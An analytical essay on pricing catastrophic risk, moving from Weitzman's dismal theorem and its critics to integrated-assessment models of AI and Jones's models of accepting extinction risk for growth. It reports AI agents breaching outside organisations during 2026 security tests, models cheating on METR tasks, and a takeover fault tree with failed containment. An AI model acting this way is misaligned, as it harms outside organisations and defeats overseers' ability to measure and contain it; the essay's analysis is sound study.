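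When people estimate the width of a distribution from a limited number of observations, the small chance that they have underestimated it can account for almost all of the danger. Suppose they are 99% sure that the standard deviation is 1 but allow a 1% chance that it is 3. If it is 1, the chance of a result at least six units below the average is about one in a billion. If it is 3, the chance is about 1 in 44. Weighting the two chances by their probabilities gives about 1 in 4,400, which is some 230,000 times the chance when the standard deviation is 1.

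Weitzman allows the bell curve to have any width. His forecasters start with a belief that favours no particular width and update it as observations arrive. The bell curve then becomes a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has a fat tail. Suppose the probability density in that tail falls with the tenth power of the distance from the centre, measured in logarithms. Moving from a thousandth of today's consumption to a millionth roughly doubles the distance, so the density falls about 1,000-fold. With η = 2, the value of an extra unit of consumption rises a millionfold. Moving on to a trillionth doubles the distance again, so the density falls by another factor of about 1,000, while the value of an extra unit rises a further trillionfold.

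More observations raise the power above ten, but the value still eventually grows faster than the probability falls, because ordinary outcomes carry little information about very rare ones. In this version the average is infinite at any positive level of risk aversion, whereas in the simple version whether it is infinite depends on whether k exceeds η. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, points out that this is because Weitzman puts the fat tail on the logarithm of consumption instead of consumption itself. This is a much stronger assumption.

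To show that the problem could matter for climate policy, Weitzman took 22 published studies of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. He averaged their upper estimates and got a 5% chance of more than 7°C and about a 1% chance of more than 10°C. After allowing for carbon and methane from thawing soils, he settled on 5% for more than 10°C and 1% for more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain" and, as part of his argument, said that nobody could do much better.

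Nordhaus objects to averaging the upper limits of separate studies. Combining the data from a study with 10 observations and one with 10,000 gives almost the same precision as the larger study alone. In his example, averaging the two studies' limits instead makes the error about 18 times too large. His criticism of the numbers is sound, and they probably overstate the chance of extreme warming, but the theorem does not depend on them.

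### The floor under consumption

Weitzman knew that readers would want to remove the infinity by setting a limit somewhere, and he set one himself. He assumed a floor, below which people die, and derived it from a number λ (lambda) modelled on the value of a statistical life. λ is the value of avoiding the catastrophe, as a multiple of one person's yearly consumption. With η = 2, the floor is

Floor = 1 / (1 + λ)

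Estimates of the value of a statistical life are around 100 times yearly consumption, which puts the floor at about 1% of today's consumption. Weitzman expected the value of civilization, or of life on Earth, to be much higher. A λ of 1,000 would lower the floor to about 0.1%.

Under the dismal theorem, for any finite amount of data, the expected value of a sure unit grows without limit as λ grows. If λ is fixed, the estimate converges to the true value with enough data. The outcome therefore depends on whether we know enough about the tail for the λ in question, and Weitzman thought we did not for climate change.

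He argued that any other limit, whether on temperature, probability or welfare, causes the same problem, because it replaces infinity with a large number that depends on where the economist sets the limit. In his view, the only real solution is strong prior knowledge that total losses are bounded, as when a risk threatens one small part of a person's wealth. He therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who left fat tails out of a cost-benefit analysis of climate change.

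### Nordhaus on the conditions

Nordhaus illustrates the dismal theorem with a building code near an earthquake fault. Planning for the worst earthquake in 100 years might mean keeping buildings 100 metres from the fault. If planning for rarer earthquakes barely changes that distance, the tail is unimportant. Under the theorem, the distance would keep growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, and no distance would be right.

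The unlimited version of Weitzman's theorem requires welfare to fall without limit as consumption approaches zero, which Nordhaus considers unrealistic. Suppose an asteroid might wipe out humanity and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Weitzman's welfare formula with no floor implies that people should pay even if the chance of impact is 10^(−1,000,000). Real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinous. The example is a strong argument against the unlimited version, but a weaker one against the version with a floor, in which people would refuse to pay once the probability was low enough.

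He also notes that the theorem does not model policy. A risk can have an infinite expected loss and still be irrelevant to a decision if nothing people do would affect the worst outcomes, as with an asteroid too large to deflect. The choice of policy depends on how much each action would change the tail, which the theorem's assumptions do not determine.

To see how fat the tail has been in practice, Nordhaus then measured changes in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by at least 15% in about 11% of the periods and by more than half in about 1%. Wars and swings in commodity prices caused many of the worst falls. He estimated a tail exponent of 4.2 for all the disasters together, which gives an expected value of only 1.9 when η = 2. Using a round figure of 3 for the exponent, he concluded that the expected value would be infinite only if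 risk aversion were at least 4, which he considers higher than economists normally observe.

The data support him less firmly than this suggests. He fitted the exponent to the cumulative distribution, so it equals k in the simple version, and with k = 3 a risk aversion of 3 would be enough to make the average infinite. For falls of more than 70%, his estimate drops to 2.4 with a standard error of 0.75. An exponent one standard error lower, at 1.65, would make the average infinite even with Weitzman's η of 2. The deepest falls all come from one country, Liberia. Unlike the world as a whole, a country in crisis can also get help from abroad.

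### Limits on temperature and on value

Christopher Costello and three co-authors showed in 2010 that the infinity disappears if the planet's sensitivity to carbon dioxide has an upper limit. Nordhaus tried to find that limit from 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core records. Carbon dioxide warms the planet, but warming also releases carbon dioxide, so a simple fit between the two overstates how much warming carbon dioxide causes and can serve as an upper limit. His fit gave nearly 11°C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide, and he suggested cutting off the distribution of possible sensitivities at about 12°C.

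A limit of this kind solves the mathematical problem but leaves most of the practical one. At 12°C, the DICE curve gives a loss of half of output, so with η = 2 an extra unit of consumption is worth four times its normal value. Weitzman's 2012 curve gives a loss of 99%, which raises that multiple to 10,000. Weitzman anticipated this objection in 2009, arguing that even if physics limits the temperature, economists know so little about the damage at very high temperatures that the loss is unbounded for practical purposes.

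In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2011) limits the value of the extra unit instead. He argues that an infinite value makes little sense, and that once the value has a maximum, the average is finite however fat the tail. A thin tail can then justify more spending than a fat one. Suppose a unit is never worth more than 100 times its normal value. A 1% chance of losing 90% or more then adds at most 1 to the average. A 5% chance of losing exactly 80%, with no chance of losing more, adds 1.25. Policymakers should therefore consider how likely serious losses are as well as the shape of the far tail.

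Pindyck's argument removes the infinity, but the maximum has the same weakness as Weitzman's floor. Whether a thin tail matters more than a fat one depends on the maximum, which is as hard to measure as λ. Raising the maximum from 100 to 10,000 increases the most that the fat-tailed risk can add from 1 to 100, while the thin-tailed risk still adds 1.25.

In *On welfare frameworks and catastrophic climate risks*, Millner (2013) sorts objections to the theorem into three groups. Some critics hold that the theorem may be irrelevant to cost-benefit analysis of climate policy, others doubt that the tail is fat, and the rest question how the welfare function behaves. He finds that the first two groups of objections are formally valid.

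The welfare function matters because economists have to extrapolate its behaviour near zero consumption. In the standard formula, welfare does not fall without limit if η is below 1. Economists estimate η from choices such as how much people save or how much insurance they buy. These choices involve losing part of one's income, so they are weak evidence of how bad it would be to lose everything. A formula that fits everyday risks can still be badly wrong about extinction, much as a damage curve that fits 1.5°C of warming can be wrong about 6°C.

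### Weitzman's later position

In a symposium with Nordhaus and Pindyck, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technical details. Weitzman (2013) went further in *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon*, calling the infinite result "absurd" because no society would pay an infinite amount to avoid one unit of carbon dioxide.

The later paper also changes the benefit that people pay for. In the 2009 paper, the benefit was one unit of consumption, guaranteed even if civilization collapsed. In the later paper, cutting emissions raises future consumption by a percentage, whatever the outcome. People who have lost nearly everything gain very little from a 1% increase, so the extreme cases count for less. In the simple version with k = 1 and η = 2, the expected value of a proportional gain is about 7 if at least a thousandth of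 consumption survives and about 14 if at least a millionth survives, compared with 1,000 and 1,000,000 for a guaranteed unit.

This change makes a large difference, because few real investments pay out in full after a collapse. A sea wall, for example, is of little use to a city that nobody lives in. The social cost of carbon still becomes infinite in Weitzman's new model, but only because he again assumes that the probability of disaster falls slowly compared with the logarithm of the loss. He admits that he has no good justification for this assumption.

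He lists other possible mistakes in the model. The probabilities may fall faster than he assumed, the welfare formula may not apply near zero, and the worst outcomes may arrive so late that discounting cancels them. Climate physics supports the last possibility. Stand-Up Economist's *Climate change fat tails my paper with Gerard Roe* explains that the oceans delay warming and that the highest climate sensitivities take the longest to have their full effect. Discounting would not cancel the losses from a catastrophe that arrives quickly.

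Weitzman concludes that the theorem is best understood as "a cautionary tale", a warning that economists should examine the tail before deciding that it is safe to ignore. He also calls Millner's overall assessment of the debate fair. His position here is much weaker than the one he took in 2009, and easier to defend. It also suggests the simple test of extending a model to more extreme outcomes to see whether the recommended policy changes.

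In *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011), Simon Dietz put fat-tailed distributions for climate sensitivity and economic costs into an integrated assessment model. The results depended strongly on the tails, but under plausible assumptions impatience could still matter. Ackerman, Stanton and Bueno (2010) found that DICE produces disastrous economic outcomes when its key uncertain parameters take plausible values.

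Such tests have to search the tail deliberately, because a model that draws 10,000 random futures has only about a 10% chance of including even one outcome with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Weitzman therefore recommended that modellers heavily oversample the worst cases, including losses of 99% of consumption or more, and then weight them to correct for the oversampling.

### Several catastrophes at once

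Governments face several possible catastrophes at the same time. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting catastrophes*, show that preventing all of them may be a mistake even if preventing each one would be worth more than it costs. The usual approach of comparing costs and benefits separately for each catastrophe can therefore lead to the wrong decision.

Suppose η is 2, consumption grows 2% a year and impatience is also 2% a year. Five possible catastrophes each have a 1% chance of happening in any year, and each would permanently destroy a third of consumption. Preventing any one of them would cost 18% of consumption for ever.

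With η = 2, people want to minimize the discounted sum of 1/consumption over all future years. Without catastrophes, the terms of this sum would shrink by 4% a year, 2% from growth and 2% from impatience. Losing a third of consumption raises 1/consumption by half, so a 1% yearly chance of such a loss slows the shrinkage by half a percentage point. Five such risks reduce the rate from 4% to 1.5%, and preventing one raises it to 2%. The sum is proportional to one divided by the rate, so it falls by a quarter. People would therefore give up as much as 25% of consumption to prevent the first of the five catastrophes, more than the 18% it costs.

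| Catastrophes prevented | Value of preventing the next one | Total gain, as a share of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 9% |
| 2 | 17% | 12% |
| 3 | 14% | 10% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 5% |
| 5 | – | −1% |

Preventing any one of the five catastrophes passes the usual cost-benefit test when the other four are still possible. But people should prevent only two, and preventing all five would leave them slightly worse off than preventing none. Each catastrophe prevented makes the future safer, so preventing the next one is worth less. The table also shows that one danger can make it more worthwhile to prevent another. If only one of these catastrophes were possible, preventing it would be worth 12.5%, which is less than it costs.

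Priorities can also change with the number of catastrophes people can prevent. In a variation on the same economy, a single larger catastrophe replaces three of the five. It has a 1% chance of happening each year and would destroy 60% of consumption. Preventing it costs 39% of consumption, and preventing each of the two smaller ones now costs 10%. If people can prevent only one, the large one is the best choice, with a gain of 22% compared with 20% for a small one. If they can prevent as many as they like, they should prevent only the two small ones, for a gain of 35% compared with 32% for preventing all three.

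These effects are strong because the costs and benefits are large shares of consumption. If each programme cost a hundredth of a percent of consumption and was worth twice that, a government could judge them one at a time with little error. For risks that threaten most of what people have, it needs to consider all the programmes together.

### If extinction has a finite value

In the simple version, the infinity comes from outcomes with ever-poorer survivors. Extinction leaves no survivors, so economists have to value it separately. If they give it a finite value λ, the infinity from this source disappears, leaving only λ and a probability p.

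Weitzman's welfare formula makes the calculation short. With η = 2, the share of consumption that people would give up to remove the risk is

w = λp / (1 + λp)

He gives the example of a λ of 1,000 and a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life. Then λp is 5, and people would give up five-sixths (83%) of their consumption. This ignores discounting, which would reduce the amount if the catastrophe were far in the future.

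| Chance of extinction | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| 0.05% | 5% | 33% | 83% |
| 0.005% | 0.5% | 5% | 33% |

Only the product of how likely extinction is and how bad it would be matters, so making extinction ten times as likely has the same effect as making it ten times as bad. Two economists who agree about the probability can still disagree about whether to spend 5% of consumption or 83% because they differ on how bad extinction would be.

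The evidence for λ is thin. The figure of 100 comes from people's choices about small risks to themselves, and Weitzman hoped at best to be right within a factor of about ten. It is also unclear whether λ should include people who would otherwise have been born. Méjean notes in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* that economists have largely ignored how to value changes in population, including those a climate catastrophe could cause.

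Evidence about p varies between dangers. Weitzman compared climate change with an asteroid of a size that hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. The chance of such an impact in the next two centuries is about 2 in a million. If the impact would end life, a λ of 1,000 would justify giving up about 0.2% of consumption to prevent it. His list of comparable dangers also included "runaway computer systems", but he did not estimate their probability, and there are no recorded cases from which to calculate it.

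## What replaces temperature when the driver is AI?

Climate economists also lack records of the worst outcomes, but they can measure temperature, the driver of every loss in DICE. A similar model of AI needs a measurable driver in place of temperature, a link from that driver to harm, and data to estimate the link.

Linking AI to losses is the hardest part. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a loss function for AI requires definitions and evidence for the disturbances, their dependence on each other, the measure of loss and the probabilities. A claim about extinction also requires an explanation of why the remaining routes to survival or recovery would fail.

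Two recent models put AI inside integrated assessment. Neither appears to include a loss from an AI catastrophe.

### From computing power to growth

*GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, is a model by Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. Its driver is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so doubling either one has the same effect.

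A social planner spends part of world output on chips and on research into better hardware and software. Some of the resulting compute goes to training AI systems and the rest to running them. Training compute determines which tasks AI can do. Adding more automates no new tasks until the total passes a threshold, after which each tenfold increase automates the same additional share of tasks until AI can do all of them. For example, if automation began at 10^28 operations and finished at 10^36, a training run of 10^30 would automate 25% of tasks and one of 10^32 would automate 50%.

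The compute left for running AI supplies "digital workers". The number of digital workers on each task is the compute assigned to that task divided by the compute needed to match one person. Human and digital workers together make up effective labour, which combines with capital and land to produce output. Part of that output pays for more compute, and the process repeats.

Epoch assumes that tasks complement each other, so the tasks that only people can do limit how much the others add to output. The table shows the size of this effect with unlimited AI labour on every automated task and a substitution parameter of −1, which is one of the settings the equations allow.

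| Share of tasks automated | Effective labour if people can switch tasks | Effective labour if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 100 |

Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, and no economy has ever been close to that point. The benefit side of an AI model, like a climate damage curve at 6°C, therefore extrapolates far beyond observed conditions. With its own settings, Epoch AI finds that growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year. It warns that some of the model's predictions are unrealistic. With the default settings, for example, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI. Epoch also says that the results are conditional on the assumptions and are not its own forecasts.

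This loop does not include catastrophe. The planner maximises welfare from consumption, and the model tracks labour, capital, chips, the largest training run, hardware and software efficiency, and total effective compute. AI never destroys any of these, and the human workforce grows at a fixed rate whatever AI does. Two optional additions cover uncertainty about how much AI can automate and the benefits of research that investors fail to capture. The closest thing to damage is a physical limit on heat, which Epoch AI includes as a ceiling on the amount of computing possible each year. This ceiling slows the growth of compute without harming people.

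This omission matters for policy. Epoch suggests using the model to study caps on large training runs or taxes on hardware. But in the basic version, a cap can never raise welfare, however dangerous AI is in reality. The planner already has the best available plan, so a cap only removes options, and the model contains no danger for it to reduce.

A modeller could add a loss in one line, by subtracting a share of output that rises with compute or by lowering the chance that each future year arrives. But the share of automated tasks cannot rise above 100%, so further training compute has no effect in the model once the largest training run is big enough to automate everything. Many fears about AI concern systems well beyond that point. Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the paper for Epoch, objected that some of its assumptions are "effectively equivalent to ignoring superhuman performance".

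Another reviewer, Ben Golub, was more sympathetic. He wrote that such modelling has to start somewhere and that writing down functional forms provides "a starting point to argue about". This is a good defence of the growth equations, because economists have long records of capital, labour and output to argue from, but they would have no such records for a catastrophe term.

### AI inside a climate model

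DICE-AI, the version of DICE that Ye and colleagues published in August 2026, does have AI in its damage function. But there AI reduces the damage, by helping people adapt to climate change:

D = [0.58 + 0.42 × (0.95/K)^0.1736] × 0.003467 × T²

K is the stock of AI capital in trillions of dollars, which Ye and colleagues put at 0.95 in 2020. The part outside the brackets is the DICE quadratic, and the part inside starts at 1 and falls as K grows.

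| AI capital | Share of climate damage that remains | Loss at 3°C |
|---|---|---|
| $0.95 trillion (2020) | 100% | 3.12% |
| $1.9 trillion | 95% | 2.97% |
| $51.5 trillion (2050, with weak climate policy) | 79% | 2.46% |
| Unlimited | 58% | 1.81% |

Doubling AI capital from its 2020 level therefore cuts climate damage by about 5%, and later doublings cut it by less. Going from half to three-quarters of the maximum benefit would take another 54-fold increase in AI capital, to about $2,800 trillion.

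The numbers in the brackets come mainly from two assumptions. Ye and colleagues divided the 3.12% loss among 17 categories and assumed that unlimited AI would halve the loss in ten of them, including health and farming, and leave the other seven unchanged. They then assumed that AI would achieve half of this maximum by 2050. They acknowledge that there is no empirical evidence yet for estimating how far AI can reduce climate impacts. The ten categories also include "catastrophe", which means a climate catastrophe and accounts for a loss of 0.24% of output.

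In this model, AI does harm only by adding to emissions. With weak climate policy, AI that affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did adds 0.1°C to warming in 2100, and AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution adds 0.8°C. The climate costs cancel about a fifth of AI's gains in the first case and a quarter in the second. These estimates are useful for AI's effect on the climate, but they don't cover what happens if people lose control of an AI system or use it to make a weapon.

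The results also depend heavily on the damage curve. Ye and colleagues tried two alternative curves from a recent meta-analysis. In the milder growth case with weak climate policy, AI's climate costs equalled 5% of its gains with one curve and 106% with the other. The estimates differ this much even though scientists can measure the driver and economists have studied this kind of damage for more than thirty years.

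### Extending the method to other catastrophes

Researchers proposed wider uses of integrated assessment before these AI models existed. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, wanted a single assessment of nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, AI and other dangers. They meant a study that combines many lines of research, without the model economy that DICE and GATE have. Their rule for comparing actions is

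Expected benefit per dollar = (P₀ − P₁) × X / cost

P₀ is the probability of a global catastrophe without the action, P₁ is the probability with it, and X is how bad the catastrophe would be. If X is the same for every action, it doesn't affect their ranking. An action that costs $100 million and cuts the probability by 0.01 percentage points is twice as cost-effective as one that costs $1 billion and cuts it by 0.05 points, whatever the value of X.

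This avoids the damage function, but only when dividing a fixed budget. Setting the size of the budget still requires X. Baum and Barrett also point out that the rule treats all catastrophes as equally severe, although the world might recover from some of them.

For AI they describe a fault tree, a diagram of the conditions that would have to hold for a disaster to occur. In their version a superintelligent system takes over if six conditions hold:

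- Superintelligence is physically possible.
- Someone creates an AI that begins to improve itself.
- Containment fails.
- People fail to give the system safe goals.
- It does not adopt safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it.

If each condition has a 50% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe is 1.6%. At 80% each it is 26%, and at 90% each it is 53%. Modest disagreements about each step therefore produce very different overall probabilities, and Baum and Barrett accept that such estimates will often be uncertain. The tree also has no driver, so it gives one probability of catastrophe, whereas a hazard function would have to show how that probability changes as AI becomes more capable.

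Even a well-measured driver may not lead to a loss estimate. Baum and Barrett consider asteroids perhaps the best understood of these dangers. They cite a 2016 study by Reinhardt and colleagues, who used an asteroid's size, density, speed and angle to calculate the probability of an impact of at least 200 megatons. But asteroid researchers still lack a damage function, because it is unclear what such an impact would do to people or to civilization in the long run.

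In a talk from about 2019 on the research behind *The mortality cost of carbon*, Daniel Bressler observed that the population in DICE is the same at 1°C of warming as at 10°C. In his version, warming raises the death rate through illness, murder and war, which leaves fewer workers and reduces output. With 4.1°C of warming by 2100, he projected 76 million additional deaths over 80 years, and the social cost of climate change tripled. He valued each death by the welfare the person would otherwise have enjoyed, because he considered the value of a statistical life suitable only when deaths are few and hardly affect the economy.

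A model of AI catastrophe would need a population that can fall in this way. Bressler sketched the same extension for pandemics but did not carry it out. Epidemiologists have a standard model of how a disease spreads, which would supply the process outside the economy. AI researchers have no equivalent model for estimating deaths from a system's capability.

Bressler assumed that, without warming, war would kill 1.72 people per 100,000 each year, the average of the previous 27 years. At the height of the Second World War, the rate was about 200 per 100,000. He called his figure "probably a gross underestimate", since the largest wars account for most of the deaths. A model calibrated on years without a catastrophe can miss most of the danger, and all the data on advanced AI so far come from such years.

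### Four candidates for the driver

The main candidates to replace temperature are training compute, scores on capability tests, the length of tasks a system can complete, and how widely people use AI.

| Driver | Advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A physical quantity that developers can count | What the system can do, and what it does with its abilities |
| Capability scores | Closer to what the system can do | Ability beyond the top of the test; the scale is arbitrary |
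| Length of task | Measured in hours, with no fixed maximum | Reliability on long tasks, and harm that needs only short ones |
| Adoption | Shows how exposed the economy is | Systems that cause harm before release |

Training compute is the easiest measure of AI progress to fit into an economic model because companies buy it, but it is still a poor summary of that progress. *GATE* acknowledges that effective compute puts all software improvements on one scale, although some make existing tasks cheaper and others make new tasks possible. It also acknowledges that the measure leaves out the quantity and quality of data. Two systems with the same compute could differ greatly in what they can do, and the compute figure would not show who has access to them or what safeguards they have.

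AI spending is also hard to measure. Published investment figures omit spending by listed companies and governments, so Ye and colleagues multiplied them by 1.9 to estimate AI capital for DICE-AI.

A less obvious problem with capability scores is that the shape of the damage curve depends on how the score is scaled. Suppose the loss from AI rises with the square of a test score. If the test's designers reported the squared score instead, systems would rank in the same order, but the damage curve would become a straight line. Arguing about whether the curve is quadratic or cubic makes little sense until people agree on what one more point means. Temperature does not have this problem, because a degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale.

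Task length at least has a natural unit. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports a "time horizon", which is the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In June 2026, METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. A third way of scoring those runs gave 71 hours. METR did not consider the figures robust, and had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

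The highest estimate of the horizon is at least 24 times the lowest, depending on the scoring rule. In climate terms, this is like not knowing whether the planet has warmed by 0.5°C or 12°C. If losses rose with the square of the horizon, the choice of scoring rule would change the predicted loss by a factor of more than 500. If horizons double every four months, the gap between the two estimates equals about a year and a half of progress.

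Choosing one scoring rule would make the figures consistent, but not necessarily a good measure of danger. A system that cheats on a test may be more dangerous than one that fails without cheating, yet counting cheating as failure lowers the cheating system's score on the driver.

Adoption is the best of the four for gradual harms such as job losses or fraud, which grow with the number of users. It works badly for harm from a single powerful system. The AI agents that broke into outside organisations in 2026 were taking part in their developers' own tests, so tracking how many firms had adopted AI would have given no warning of the break-ins.

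A combination of drivers might work better than any single one. But each added driver gives the modeller another relationship to estimate, and there is already too little data to estimate even one.

### The 2026 break-ins as data

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) describes the largest of these incidents. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anadolu Agency, July 2026). A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

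These are counts of agents, organisations and machines, but a damage function requires losses expressed in money. It is unclear whether anyone has published an estimate of what the break-ins cost. A full estimate would have to include staff time, lost business and repairs, and probably some of the later spending on security.

Even knowing the exact total cost of the incidents would barely constrain the damage curve. Suppose they cost $100 million in a world economy of $100 trillion. The table extends three curves from that point.

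| Shape of the curve | Loss today | Loss at 10 times today's driver | Loss at 100 times today's driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion (0.01% of output) |
| Quadratic | $100 million | $10 billion | $1 trillion (1%) |
| Cubic | $100 million | $100 billion | $100 trillion (100%) |

All three curves fit today's loss exactly, but at 100 times the driver's current level, one predicts a loss that few people would notice and another predicts the loss of everything. We can't infer how sharply the curve bends from a single small loss.

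A second observation would help us choose between the three curves only if losses varied little by chance. At half the driver's current level, the curves predict losses of $50 million, $25 million and $12.5 million, and one unlucky break-in could cost more than the differences between those predictions.

Insurers usually separate how often events happen from how much each one costs. *Dark Speculation* (2025) applies this method to AI and, in one simple case, assumes that loss sizes follow an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. If the average incident costs $10 million, the chance that a given incident costs more than $1 billion is then effectively zero. If instead every incident costs at least $1 million and a loss ten times as large is ten times as rare, one incident in 1,000 would cost more than $1 billion. The chance that ten incidents all cost less than $1 billion is effectively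 100% under the first assumption and 99% under the second, so seeing no larger loss in ten incidents gives almost no reason to prefer either assumption.

The lack of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence about the hazard rate. At 95% confidence, five years without one would rule out only rates above about 0.6 a year, equivalent to a 45% chance of catastrophe each year. If AI is becoming more capable, the early years are less informative about later ones.

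A longer record of break-ins would help in setting insurance premiums or deciding how much to spend on computer security, but using it to predict extinction requires assuming that extinction is a larger version of the same event. Victims of a break-in may lose some weeks of work before they restore their systems. For a catastrophe to kill everyone, every attempt at recovery would have to fail, and we cannot estimate how likely that is from incidents in which recovery succeeded.

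Some researchers assign losses to imagined events, as *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) does. Many economists instead leave out the driver and start with an assumed probability of extinction.

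## How do economists price a chance of human extinction from AI?

A model that starts with an assumed probability of extinction also needs numbers for how much AI would improve life if it went well and how much survival is worth. It doesn't need a driver or a record of past losses. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, has built two such models. He uses one to study how much risk people should accept in return for faster growth, and the other to study how much they should spend to reduce the risk. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, economists in Warsaw and Vienna, address both questions in a third model.

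### Faster growth against a constant hazard

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when people should continue with AI and when they should stop. In the draft version, Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, people choose how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. Consumption grows by 10% a year while it runs, and there is a constant hazard rate, δ, of human extinction. With today's consumption set to 1,

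Consumption after T years = e^(0.1 × T)

Chance that humanity survives = e^(−δ × T)

To keep the algebra short, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and that the survivors then live at the new level for ever. Their welfare each year is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−η) / (1−η), or ū + log c when η = 1

Death has a utility of zero. When η is above 1, the second term is negative at every level of consumption, so without the constant ū everyone would be better off dead. Jones sets ū from the value of a statistical life. If a 40-year-old American has 40 years left and the value of a statistical life is $10 million, each year is worth $250,000, about six times average yearly consumption of $40,000. This makes ū 6 when η is 1 and 7 when η is 2.

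Running the AI slightly longer costs δ × u(c), the chance of losing everything, and gains 0.1 × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of an extra unit of consumption. People should stop when the two are equal:

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = 0.1 / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra consumption means less to them. With a hazard of 1% a year, they should stop when this value reaches 10.

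| η | Years of running AI | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the hazard, the yearly chance that AI causes human extinction, is 2%, people should stop using AI when a year of life is worth 5 years of consumption. A year of life is already worth 6, so they should never start, whatever the value of η. They should start only if the hazard is below about 1.7% a year. Jones calls his two hazard rates, 1% and 2%, "completely made up", and no evidence about AI could distinguish between them.

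Oddly, the log case (η = 1) also implies that people accept a larger total risk of extinction when the technology is safer, because utility in this formula rises without limit as they get richer. If the hazard falls to 0.5% a year, they run the AI for 140 years, become more than a million times richer and accept a 50% chance of extinction in total.

The answer also depends on how rich the person choosing is. For an American with half the average consumption and η = 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption. Even at the 2% hazard, this person would run the AI for about five years, accepting a 10% risk of extinction. Jones expects poor people to be more willing than rich people to take such gambles, so using a rich country's value of life gives a more cautious answer than many of the world's people would choose.

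### Why a ceiling on welfare matters

With η = 2, yearly welfare is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite consumption would raise it by only a sixth. Log welfare has no ceiling, and every 55-fold increase in consumption adds the same amount.

In Jones's second version of the model, the risk comes once, when people adopt AI. People choose between accepting that risk and continuing with ordinary growth of 2% a year. The table gives the largest risk they should accept.

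| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Raising welfare from 6 to 7 immediately would justify an extinction risk of one in seven, or about 14%. But ordinary growth would close half of that gap anyway, after discounting, so only the other half counts as a benefit of AI, and the risk it justifies is 7.1%.

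If η is 1 or below, infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain death. This reverses Weitzman's problem, in which an infinite loss outweighed everything else. Jones finds the result unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values above 1. It is still hard to test which row is right, because nobody can observe how people value consumption dozens of times higher than in today's rich countries.

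### If AI also helps people live longer

The last two columns of the table show the results if AI cuts the ordinary death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With η = 2 and 10% growth, the largest acceptable risk then rises from 4.9% to 29%.

Almost all of that increase comes from the extra years of life. Jones discounts the future at the death rate plus 1% a year for impatience net of births. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% cuts the total discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which increases the discounted number of years lived by a third. A 25% risk of extinction would cancel that gain. The value of extra years has no ceiling, unlike the value of extra consumption, so the result barely depends on η.

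This is the strongest argument in these models for accepting a sizeable risk, and it assumes that AI will deliver the medical progress and that people have no safer way of getting it. If slower or narrower AI could halve the death rate a few decades later, the fair comparison would be with that future, and the acceptable risk would be much smaller.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will develop AI anyway. His short calculation uses the $10 million that US agencies put on a life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth

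1% × $10,000,000 = $100,000 per person

The $100,000 is more than a year of US output per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, it is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of output. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of output. He acknowledges many limits to the comparison, including that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% was the right amount to give up.

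The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk. How much to spend depends on how much risk the money removes. Let y be income, x spending on safety, δ(x) the remaining risk and V the discounted value of surviving. People choose x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × V

At the best x, one more dollar makes no difference, which gives

u′(y − x) = −δ′(x) × V

The left side is the welfare cost of the last dollar. The right side is the fall in risk that it buys, multiplied by the value of survival. Jones rearranges this into a ratio:

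Spending / consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

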